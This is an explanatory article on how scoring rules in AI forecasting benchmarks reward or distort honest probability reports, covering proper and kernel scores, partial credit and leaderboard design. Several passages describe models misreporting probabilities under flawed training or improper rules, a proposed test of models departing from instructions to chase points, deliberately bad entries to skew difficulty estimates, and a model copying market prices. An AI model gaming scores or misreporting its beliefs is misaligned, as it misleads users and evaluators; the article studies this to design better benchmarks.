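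In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a forecaster loses points. It may miss relevant evidence, or state probabilities its evidence doesn't support. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with a Brier-type reward, then gave the trained and untrained versions the same articles. The trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better, on a scale from 0 to 2. Switching to the articles the trained version had found improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the benefit came from how the model used its evidence. That includes weighing the evidence better as well as reporting the result more faithfully.

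A strictly proper reward can still produce distorted probabilities if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In its usual form, it then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance of an event, and the model's reports vary slightly around 80%. Small differences between the reports change the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so cases where the event happens get four times the weight they should relative to cases where it doesn't. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the algorithm's target odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which pulls the reports towards 94%.

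Ye and colleagues trained versions with and without this division, using both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Division made the probabilities too extreme and worsened both scores, but accuracy barely changed, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would not have shown the problem. The model misreports here because of a flaw in training, and it loses points by doing so.

Even without that flaw, the choice among strictly proper rewards affects the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions with five such rewards and tested it on 965 others. The table below shows three of the results, and lower is better in both columns.

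| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The Beta(8,8) score mainly penalises errors in probabilities near 50%. Stating 1% instead of 5% barely lowers the expected score, so training does little to correct that error, although only the honest probability gets the best expected score. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But anyone who trains a model under two credit rules should expect its probabilities to differ somewhat, even if neither rule rewards misreporting.

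### Rewarding the research process instead of the outcome

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes DeepForecaster, whose final stage of training based rewards on an AI judge's scores rather than on outcomes. The judge gave each stretch of its research 0, 1 or 2 points on up to 15 criteria, such as whether the searches were relevant and whether the evidence justified the probability. Fabricated facts and other serious faults led to a reward of −1. This system rewards an honest 70% more than an exaggerated 90% only if the judge notices the exaggeration.

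On 126 questions from Polymarket, the original model had a Brier score of 0.221. Software that helps it summarise its research, together with training on examples, lowered this to 0.162. Training with the graded rewards then lowered it to 0.147 using the PPO algorithm and 0.160 using GRPO. So most of the improvement came before the judge's points had any influence.

These two versions also rank differently depending on the measure. The PPO version had the better Brier score on both sets of probability questions, but the GRPO version had the higher F1 score on FutureX's questions with several possible answers, at 73.5 to 67.7. F1 can reward ticking extra options, so a difference in how many options the versions ticked could account for some of that gap, though the averages don't show whether it did.

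### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have varied a partial-credit rule for forecasts and measured how a model's answers changed. Tan and colleagues came closest, but they marked every answer as right or wrong and left partial credit to future work.

A suitable experiment could use questions with three ordered outcomes, like the central-bank example. The researcher would give a model a fixed set of articles and ask for probabilities in several separate conversations to measure how stable they are. In further conversations with the same articles, the prompt would state one of three credit rules but always ask the model to name the single most likely outcome.

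| Rule in the prompt | Exact | One step off | Two steps off | Best report if cut, hold and raise have 40%, 25% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers only | 10 | 0 | 0 | Cut |
| Half credit for a near miss | 10 | 5 | 0 | Hold |
| Half credit for any wrong answer | 10 | 5 | 5 | Cut |

The rule in the last row is a control. It contains the same numbers as the near-miss rule but gives a model no reason to answer with anything other than the most likely outcome, so it would show whether merely mentioning partial credit makes a model more cautious.

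A question is useful only if the model's own probabilities imply different best reports under the first two rules. If all beliefs were equally common, one question in six would qualify, or about 100 out of 600. If the model gave the middle answer to 20 of these under exact-only credit, 22 under the control and 65 under near-miss credit, that would be strong evidence that it had adapted to the rule against its instructions. With 100 questions, a difference of about 14 percentage points between two rules would be too large to attribute to chance.

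Adding the equitable table from Potts and colleagues would test the opposite response, since it can reward an answer at the end of the scale even when the middle is most likely. A model that followed the points would give more extreme answers under that table, whereas one that avoided extreme answers regardless of the points would not.

This version compares a model's answers with its own probabilities, so a researcher could finish it before any of the events took place. Repeating it with the instruction "maximise your expected points" would show whether a model that followed its original instructions could also find the report with the highest expected points.

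Another version would leave the rule out of the prompt and train copies of the same model, some with exact-only credit and others with near-miss credit. This would test for the kind of unintended tuning that Bracher suspected in FluSight. Each rule would need several training runs to separate its effect from chance. If the near-miss copies gave more middle answers but stated the same probabilities as the others, training would have taught them to misreport. Outcomes would also be needed to check whether their probabilities had moved to the middle too.

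## How can a strictly proper rule keep credit for near misses?

An organiser can remove the incentive to misreport without knowing whether models respond to it. The easiest fix is to change one sentence of the prompt. More thorough fixes involve asking models for probabilities and changing how the grader uses them.

### Change the instruction

A benchmark with three ordered outcomes and half credit for an adjacent answer can keep its scoring and ask for the median outcome instead of the most likely one. The prompt can define the median as the first outcome at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Models still submit one answer, and the grading code stays the same.

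The new instruction has to match the whole credit table. On a scale of five outcomes, the median is no longer always the best report if neighbours earn half credit and outcomes further away earn nothing. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are 45%, 0%, 10%, 0% and 45%. Reporting the median, which is the third outcome, earns an expected credit of 0.10, while reporting either end earns 0.45. The median becomes the best report again if credit falls linearly with distance (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0). If no familiar summary such as the median matches the credit table, as with football points, the organiser can print the points in the prompt and ask for the answer with the highest expected score.

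This repair is easy to make, but readers can no longer treat the leaderboard as a test of who names the most likely outcome. Answers collected under the old wording also don't belong in the same ranking. And a single answer leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who is certain of the middle outcome and one who gives it 10%, and 45% to the outcome on each side, both answer "middle" and earn the same points.

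### Let the grader choose the answer

Another repair keeps the credit table but moves the choice of answer from the forecaster to the grader. The forecaster submits a probability for each outcome. A program then finds the best report, meaning the one with the highest expected credit under those probabilities, and grades it with the table. Brehmer and Gneiting show in *Properization* (2018) that this step makes a scoring rule proper whenever a best report exists.

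For the proof, let a(q) be the answer the program picks when the forecaster reports the probabilities q, and let V be expected credit under the forecaster's belief p. The expected score is V(a(q)) for reporting q and V(a(p)) for reporting p. The program picks a(p) because no answer has a higher expected credit under p, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

With half credit for adjacent answers, a forecaster that honestly reports the earlier belief of 45%, 10% and 45% expects a credit of 0.55, because the program picks the middle answer. If it instead claims to be certain of the middle outcome, or reports 5%, 90% and 5%, it still expects 0.55. Any report that puts less than half the probability on each end leads to the same answer. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Misreporting never raises the expected credit, and lowers it only when it changes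 the program's answer. Reporting 55%, 0% and 45%, for example, would change the answer to the first outcome and lower the expected credit to 0.50.

Ordinary accuracy on yes-or-no questions is a special case. Brehmer and Gneiting start from the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. That score is improper because the best report is always 0% or 100%. If the grader rounds each report to 0% or 100% before scoring it, the result is ordinary accuracy. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that accuracy is proper, contrary to claims on statistics blogs, though it is not strictly proper, as the example of Alice and Bob showed.

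The organiser keeps the published points and gets probabilities that users such as the treasurer and the trader can apply to their own decisions. This requires every model to submit probabilities and the organiser to have a fixed way to break ties.

The method can also fail when outcomes are continuous. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a score equal to the probability a forecaster placed within a fixed distance of the outcome. If forecasters must submit smooth curves, they can always do better by making the curve narrower around one point, so the program has no best curve to pick. This problem never occurs for a table with a finite list of answers.

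They also consider measurement error in the outcome, which was the CDC's reason for crediting neighbouring bins in FluSight. If the question asks for the true value, and the organiser knows how large the measurement errors tend to be, the grader can spread out each forecast by that error before comparing it with the published figure. Honest forecasts of the true value then score best. In FluSight, by contrast, the forecasts already allowed for such errors before the grader spread them out.

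### Score the whole forecast by distance

Some strictly proper rules already give credit for being close. The standard one for ordered categories is the ranked probability score (RPS), which Epstein introduced in 1969. It turns the question into a series of yes-or-no questions (is the outcome in the first category? is it in the first or second?) and adds up the Brier scores:

RPS(q, y) = Σ [Q(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]².

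Here Q(k) is the total probability reported for categories 1 to k, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome is in one of those categories and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets its best expected score on each yes-or-no question by reporting its belief, and the running totals Q(k) determine every individual probability, so the rule is strictly proper.

For a report of 45%, 10% and 45%, the running totals are 45% and 55%. The penalty is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 if the first or last outcome happens, and 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 if the middle one does. A forecaster that is certain of the first outcome gets a penalty of 0 if it happens, 1 if the middle one does, and 2 if the last one does.

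The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to numbers, with a yes-or-no question at every point on the scale:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where F(x) is the reported probability of a value no higher than x. For a forecast that puts everything on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute miss.

The regulated price example shows how this rule differs from the tolerances in FutureX and FutureWorld. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the price stays at 100 and a 40% chance that it rises to 110. If it reports these probabilities, F equals 0.6 between the two prices, and the penalty is 10 × 0.4² = 1.6 if the price stays and 10 × 0.6² = 3.6 if it rises. The expected penalty is 2.4. Reporting 100 with certainty has an expected penalty of 4.0. Reporting 104 with certainty has an expected penalty of 4.8, although this impossible price was the best report under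 a wide tolerance.

Stating a few quantiles may be easier for a model than stating a whole curve. For an interval that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the interval score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 95 to 110 gets a penalty of 15 if the outcome is inside, 35 if it is 112 and 115 if it is 120. The multiplier of ten means that honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. Raising the upper end by one unit adds one to the penalty through the extra width, but removes ten if the outcome is higher still, so the forecaster should stop where the chance of a higher outcome is one in ten. For other intervals, the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the chance that the outcome falls outside.

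The weighted interval score is a weighted average of the scores for several of these intervals and the absolute error of the median. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asks teams for a median and 11 intervals. Bracher and colleagues show that the weighted score comes close to the CRPS when there are many evenly spaced intervals. The score uses only the 23 quantiles that a team submits, so different beliefs that share those quantiles score the same.

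They also give an example in which credit for closeness changes which forecast ranks higher. One forecast of hospital beds has a mean of 60, and another has a mean of 80 and is narrower. The number turns out to be 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69, with higher being better) because its wider tail gave 190 slightly more probability. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better weighted interval score, with a penalty of 87.8 against 103.9. A hospital that prepared for the 95% level would have had 128 beds under the forecast centred on 80 and 118 under the other, so a hospital manager would probably prefer the interval score's ranking, though a scientist comparing two explanations of the epidemic might not.

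Organisers who adopt one of these rules give up most of their hand-chosen weights. They can still make some steps matter more than others, because the RPS stays strictly proper if each yes-or-no question has its own positive weight. CRPS penalties are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a question about a share index in the thousands would outweigh one about an interest rate unless the organiser divided each penalty by a typical movement, calculated before the question opened.

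### Turn the credit table into a strictly proper rule

An organiser can also build a strictly proper rule from its own table. Let K(i, j) be the credit for answer i when outcome j happens, and suppose that the table is symmetric, so that K(i, j) = K(j, i). The forecaster reports probabilities q and scores

S(q, y) = 2 Σ q(i) K(i, y) − Σ q(i) q(j) K(i, j),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. Statisticians call this a kernel score.

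The first term is twice the average credit across the answers, weighted by their reported probabilities. On its own, this term rewards a forecaster for putting all its probability on the answer with the highest expected credit, as in the central-bank example. The second term subtracts a penalty for concentration, equal to the average credit when one random draw from the report is graded against another. The penalty is the full credit for an exact answer if the forecaster claims certainty, and less if it spreads its probability.

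To see why this works, take the expected score under the belief p and rearrange it:

expected S = Σ p(i) p(j) K(i, j) − Σ [p(i) − q(i)] [p(j) − q(j)] K(i, j).

The forecaster can't change the first sum. The second is zero if q equals p. A table is positive definite if Σ x(i) x(j) K(i, j) is above zero for every list x of numbers that aren't all zero. With such a table, any difference between report and belief makes the second sum positive and lowers the expected score, so the rule is strictly proper.

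The differences p(i) − q(i) always add up to zero, so it is enough for the condition to hold for lists that add up to zero. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) note in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that this weaker condition is also necessary when the list of outcomes is finite. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) uses the same identity for more general sets of outcomes.

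With half credit for adjacent answers and a belief of 45%, 10% and 45%, the expected scores are:

| Report | Weighted credit, doubled | Charge | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 10%, 45% (honest) | 1.010 | 0.505 | **0.505** |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Reporting certainty on the middle outcome still gets the most weighted credit, but the penalty outweighs that advantage. A small misstatement lowers the score only slightly, as the second row shows.

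A near miss still scores exactly halfway between an exact answer and a complete miss. A forecaster that is certain of the first outcome scores 1 if it happens, 0 if the middle one does and −1 if the last one does. On this table, the kernel score is 1 minus the RPS. In the central-bank example, with its 10-point scale, an honest forecaster would expect 5.33 points and one claiming certainty of "hold" would expect 2.50. The same claim earned 6.25 under the improper rule.

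### Which tables pass the test?

Suppose exact answers earn 1 point, adjacent answers earn c and all others earn nothing. When c is one half, the sum in the test can be written as squares:

Σ x(i) x(j) K(i, j) = ½ [x(1)² + (x(1) + x(2))² + … + (x(n−1) + x(n))² + x(n)²].

This can't be negative. It is zero only if every x is zero, because x(1) must be zero, which forces x(2) to be zero, and so on. If c is below one half, the table is a weighted average of this one and the exact-only table. Both pass, so their average does too. Adjacent credit of up to one half is therefore safe for any number of outcomes.

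Full adjacent credit (c = 1) rewards misreporting. With the same belief of 45%, 10% and 45%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.595, while putting 100% on the middle outcome always scores 1. For the rule to be strictly proper, c has to be below 0.75 with three outcomes, about 0.62 with four and about 0.52 with ten.

Proximity credit that falls in a straight line to zero at a fixed distance always passes the test. If a window of that width is centered on each possible value, the credit for an answer is the share of its window that overlaps the outcome's window. If the windows are stacked with heights x, the sum in the test is the area under the stack's squared height, divided by the width of a window. This is zero only if every height is zero, because the leftmost window with a nonzero height has a strip that no other such window covers.

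FutureX and FutureWorld reduce credit with the square of the miss, which can fail to give a strictly proper rule. With a tolerance of two units, a miss of one unit keeps 0.75 of the credit, which is too much when there are four or more outcomes. A forecaster who thinks four consecutive values are equally likely would expect a score of 0.53 for reporting that belief, but 0.56 for reporting 50% on the first, 50% on the third and 0% on the others. FutureWorld's tolerance also depends on the outcome, so its credit table isn't even symmetric. Both benchmarks could instead reduce credit linearly, with a tolerance fixed in advance, or use the CRPS.

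The football points in AI World Cup 2026 pass the test without any change to the weights. Each award is for a feature that the forecast shares with the result, such as the winner or the goal difference. For each award, the test adds up x within each group of scorelines that share the feature and squares the totals, so no award can contribute a negative amount. The 5 points for the exact score add five times the sum of the squares of x, which is positive. LLM-SoccerArena's points pass for the same reason, since they amount to 1 point for the outcome, 1 more for the goal difference and 3 more for the exact score.

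In the even match where each side averages 1.3 goals, a forecaster that reported its probabilities for every scoreline would expect 2.09 points from the AI World Cup 2026 table. One that put 100% on 1–0 would expect −5.94. It would score 11 if the match ended 1–0, 1 if it ended 2–1, −1 if it ended 2–0 and −11 if it got the result wrong. An organiser couldn't apply the rule fairly to past entries, because a model that gave one scoreline hadn't assigned it a probability of 100%.

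AI agents can give probabilities for scorelines, but a short list isn't enough. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026), each agent gave three ranked scorelines with probabilities before World Cup matches. In the even match, the three most likely scorelines cover only 32% of the probability, so an organiser would need a longer list or a published rule for distributing the rest.

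Near misses can also occur among categories that have no natural order. Suppose four parties in two blocs contest an election, and the benchmark gives half credit for naming the wrong party from the right bloc. That table passes, as would one with any other credit below a full point. Hilfiker and colleagues cover the general case, in which the categories form a network whose links determine how close they are. Their Resistance score treats each link as an electrical resistor and uses the resistance between two categories as the distance. If the categories form a chain, the score equals the RPS. If every category is linked to every other, it ranks forecasts as the Brier score does.

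They also prove that two common measures are improper, namely the distance from the top answer to the truth and the average distance weighted by the reported probabilities. A similar measure for image classifiers averages the distance over a classifier's top few labels. Hilfiker and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Karthik and others that reordering the labels by expected distance improves a classifier's score on this measure without retraining, even though the classifier recognises the images no better.

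Kernel scores have one main drawback, which is that they are harder to explain. Scores can be negative, and a reader can't work out a forecaster's points from its top answer alone. The table must also be symmetric, so it can't penalise overshooting more than undershooting. An organiser with an asymmetric table can let the grader choose the answer instead.

### One forecast under five rules

The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper but give no credit for near misses. With several possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's reported probability and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't. The same construction produces the Brier score, since the kernel score from the exact-only table equals 1 minus the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses only the probability reported for the outcome that happened.

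The table below compares the rules. Higher scores are better. The first two numeric columns show expected scores for a forecaster who believes the three outcomes have probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. The last two show how two other forecasts score when the first outcome happens. Both gave that outcome 30%, but one put most of the remaining probability on the outcome next to it and the other put most of it on the outcome farthest away.

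| Rule | Honest report | Certain of the middle | 30%, 60%, 10% | 30%, 10%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits weighted by reported probability | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Grader chooses the answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kernel score with half credit (1 − RPS) | 0.505 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.415 | −0.80 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.95 | −∞ | −1.20 | −1.20 |

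Only the kernel score both penalises the false claim of certainty and prefers the forecast that came closer.

### What current benchmarks do

Most benchmarks that collect probabilities don't give near-miss credit by design. In FutureEval, a bot's score for a numeric question is the logarithm of the height of its probability curve at the outcome. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the grader first raises the whole curve by a small constant to prevent extreme scores. The leaderboard then compares bots by the differences between their scores on the same question.

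Metaculus considered rules that reward closeness but kept the simpler rule it had always used. Users in its survey were fairly evenly split. Many found it counterintuitive that a nearer prediction earned nothing extra, but many also found the alternatives unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks.

A bot that submits a smooth curve gets partial credit for a near miss. If the curve is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, an outcome 5 units from the centre scores 0.5 lower than a direct hit, and one 10 units away scores 2 lower. The bot's own uncertainty determines how much credit it gets, so the organiser has no weights to choose. But if a bot puts one narrow spike at 100 and another at 110, an outcome of 103 scores as badly as one of 150.

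Prophet Arena takes its questions from a prediction market, where an event such as a championship is split into several yes-or-no propositions. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score over these propositions, so whether a near miss gets credit depends on how the market worded them. With thresholds, such as whether a price will end above 100, above 110 and above 120, the average is the RPS divided by the number of propositions, and a forecast that is off by one step loses less than one that is off by two. With ranges, such as whether the price will end between 100 and 110 or between 110 and 120, a forecast gets no credit for being close. A question writer can therefore add near-miss credit to a Brier-scored benchmark by using thresholds instead of ranges.

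Ding and colleagues grade the probabilities in their football benchmark, WC2026-Agents, with the Brier and logarithmic scores. Before Brazil played Norway, one agent gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won. The agent's Brier score was 1.005, and it would have been 0.905 after a draw, which is almost as bad. Under the ranked probability score (RPS), the agent's penalty is 0.943, and it would have been 0.343 after a draw.

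Whether a draw should count as a near miss is debatable. A draw is closer to a Brazilian win in goals than a defeat is, but someone who bet on Brazil loses the whole stake either way. Ding and colleagues have published all 416 forecasts, so anyone who prefers the RPS can recalculate the ranking without rerunning the models.

### Can models state probabilities well enough?

Every repair except changing the instruction requires probabilities from the model. A critic could object that language models are bad at stating them, so a benchmark that grades probabilities would test how well a model writes percentages instead of how well it forecasts.

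Recent results weaken this objection. On events up to October 2025, the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had calibration errors between 4.1 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the market's prices. Weaker models in the full set of 23 had errors of up to about 20 points.

The four agents in WC2026-Agents had larger errors for their top picks, from 0.068 to 0.116, because those picks won more often than the agents predicted. That may be partly luck, since the tournament had slightly fewer upsets than the betting odds implied. The agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, close to the odds' score of 0.469.

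The good calibration in both results may come partly from the market. The models in Prophet Arena received market prices with each question, and the football agents' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds.

Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots, which makes its tournaments a cleaner comparison. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. On the 21 numeric questions, which required each side to submit a whole distribution, the bots led by 3.47 after trailing by 23.2 the year before. Twenty-one questions are too few to establish a lead, and nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But nothing in these results suggests that the best bots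 can't forecast whole distributions.

Developers can also correct a model that is consistently over- or underconfident. Platt scaling uses past forecasts and their outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into ones that match how often events happened. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that this improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The correction brings the submitted probabilities closer to what the model's answers imply about the world, so it isn't hedging, and a strictly proper rule rewards it.

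Another approach is to compute the final probability instead of asking the model for it. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines these judgments with a starting estimate. The output is a set of quantiles for a number, a list of probabilities for a question with one right option, or a separate probability for each option when several can be right. With the same evidence, this did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than having the model read everything and forecast in one step. The tests included questions from FutureX, which awards points only for single answers, so probabilities can be collected for questions in that format too.

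Some models will choose answers well but state probabilities badly, and a strictly proper rule would lower their rank. An organiser who considers that unfair can have the grader choose the answer from the stated probabilities. A model that reports 30%, 40% and 30% instead of 45%, 10% and 45% then loses no credit. Publishing a strictly proper score alongside would show users which models' probabilities they can rely on.

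## What can still be gamed under a strictly proper rule?

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster maximises its expected score on a question by reporting its belief. It may still gain by misreporting if it has a different goal, such as first place on a leaderboard. Organisers can also make the rule improper if they cap the score, divide it by another quantity or leave out skipped questions.

### A prize for first place

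Suppose two forecasters compete on one yes-or-no question, and the better Brier score wins. One believes the event has an 80% chance and knows that its rival will report 90%. If it honestly reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by its own estimate. If it reports 95%, it wins if the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%. Reporting 95% worsens its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but that doesn't matter if only winning is rewarded.

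The two beliefs come from an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021). In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) had already shown that forecasters who want to beat each other should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

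Some contestants plan their entries this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, according to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021).

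*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster that is far ahead can gain by being too cautious, even when there are many questions. Forecasters had often assumed that honesty wins in the long run. For example, suppose a forecaster knows that the likelier answer to each of ten questions has an 80% chance of being right, while its only rival always answers 50%. If it reports 80%, it beats the rival when at least seven of the likelier answers are right, which has an 88% chance. If it reports 65%, it needs only six, and its chance of winning rises to 97%.

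The incentive never disappears, but it can become very weak. With 100 such questions, the honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With a fixed number of questions, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes for which a forecaster could win. But there are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must make the forecaster win in exactly the same cases.

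Their solution is to draw the winner at random and give better forecasters a higher chance. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (its own score − the average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster can't change its rivals' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score. In the example with two forecasters, the one that believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

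The drawback is that a better forecaster has only a slightly higher chance of winning. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters treat the questions as independent. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take a very large number. If one of two forecasters has a Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, it wins 51% of the lotteries. Its chance of winning the prize is about 67% after 500 questions and 98% after 10,000.

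### Floors on the score

A single wrong forecast of 0% gives a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so organisers often set a floor. FluSight's floor of −10 left only a tiny incentive to misreport, but higher floors can create a larger one. Suppose the floor is −4.6, the score for giving 1% to an event that happens. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 2% chance expects a score of −0.098 from reporting 2% and −0.092 from reporting 0%. With this floor, reporting 0% improves the expected score for any belief below about 2.7%. With a floor of −2, it would do so for any belief below about 31%.

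An organiser can remove the incentive to claim certainty by limiting the reports instead of the scores, for example by treating any report below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper, because all reports below 1% score the same.

### Dividing by a reference score

Meteorologists often publish a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by that of a simple reference forecast, such as always reporting the event's long-run frequency. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain that the skill score stays proper if the organiser fixes the reference score in advance. It stops being proper if the organiser calculates the reference from the outcomes of the same questions, although the problem disappears as the sample becomes very large.

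Dividing the forecaster's score by a reference score separately on each question can distort reports much more. Suppose the reference is a market price of 90%. Its Brier score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so dividing by it penalizes the same error 81 times as heavily when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% would get the best expected score by reporting 98.8%.

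Subtracting the reference score still leaves the honest report with the best expected score. The amount subtracted may depend on the outcome, but the forecaster's report can't change it.

### Skipped questions

As with the unreadable answers to past FutureX questions, leaving skipped questions out of the average rewards a forecaster for avoiding the hardest ones. If it believes one event has a 50% chance and another a 95% chance, its expected Brier score improves from 0.149 when it answers both questions honestly to 0.048 when it answers only the second. Its score depends on which questions it chooses, even though every probability it submits is honest. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the same criticism of average Brier scores.

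Skipping questions can improve a system's score, depending on the forecast the organiser fills in. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally replaced a missing forecast on a prediction-market question with the market's price on the day forecasts were due. A system could therefore gain by not answering when that price was likely to be more accurate than its own forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find this too generous, but they didn't want systems to gain an advantage by collecting the prices themselves.

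Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the scoring code now replaces missing forecasts with 50% and requires forecasts on 95% of the questions. Under the Brier score, a forecaster never expects to gain by replacing its honest probability with 50%, so filling in 50% removes the incentive to skip questions.

The parimutuel gambling score treats probabilities as bets. Earthquake researchers introduced it partly to handle missing forecasts without a reference model. However, *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that the score is generally improper and that the direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are included in the comparison.

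### Adding scores with different weights

An organiser can safely give some questions more weight than others if it fixes the weights in advance. Weights that depend on the outcome encourage misreporting. Suppose a benchmark triples a question's weight if a rare event happens, to reward systems that predict it. A forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance would do best by reporting 25%.

Weights based on other forecasters' reports can have the same effect, because those reports carry information about the outcome. In an example by Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster's score counts for more when others give the event a high probability. Others are more likely to give a high probability if the event is going to happen, so a forecaster who believes the event is 80% likely does best by reporting 84.3%.

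Adding an improper score to a proper one also distorts reports. Suppose a benchmark adds 1 minus the Brier score to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The second part rewards certainty, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would do best by reporting 90%. An organiser who adds partial credit for near misses to a Brier score can also bring back the incentive to misreport.

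### What ForecastBench adjusts

ForecastBench compares systems that answered different questions at different times. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half from data series such as share prices. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score gives less credit for doing well on easy questions and a smaller penalty for doing badly on hard ones, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

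On the main leaderboard, the organisers measure a market question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtract it from the forecaster's score. Copying that price exactly gives an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score is better than the market's. If the price is 90% and a forecaster believes 80%, it expects an adjusted score of −0.01 for reporting its belief and 0 for copying the price.

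A system can't influence this adjustment by changing its forecast. It could try to move the market price by trading, but the organisers subtract the same amount from every system that answered the question, so this could help it only against systems that answered other questions.

For questions from data series, a statistical model estimates difficulty from forecasters' scores, so a system's own score may affect the estimate. This doesn't necessarily make the rule improper. Suppose 100 systems answer the same questions, and the difficulty is their average Brier score. If one system improves its score by 0.10, the average improves by 0.001, so the system keeps 0.099 of its gain and honesty is still the best strategy.

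A developer with several entries might have more influence over the estimate of question difficulty. If the estimate includes all of them, one entry could forecast well in some rounds and deliberately badly in another, which would make the questions in that round look harder. The developer's main system would benefit if it had entered only that round. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

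The leaderboard then converts the adjusted score into the Brier Index by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying the result by 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but corrected this in March 2026. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58 for reporting 70% and 70 for reporting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions. The index doesn't change the ranking because the organisers apply it after averaging the scores.

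### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives many of the systems it tests the market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. At the time, GPT-4.5 led all other models, including newer ones, on market questions.

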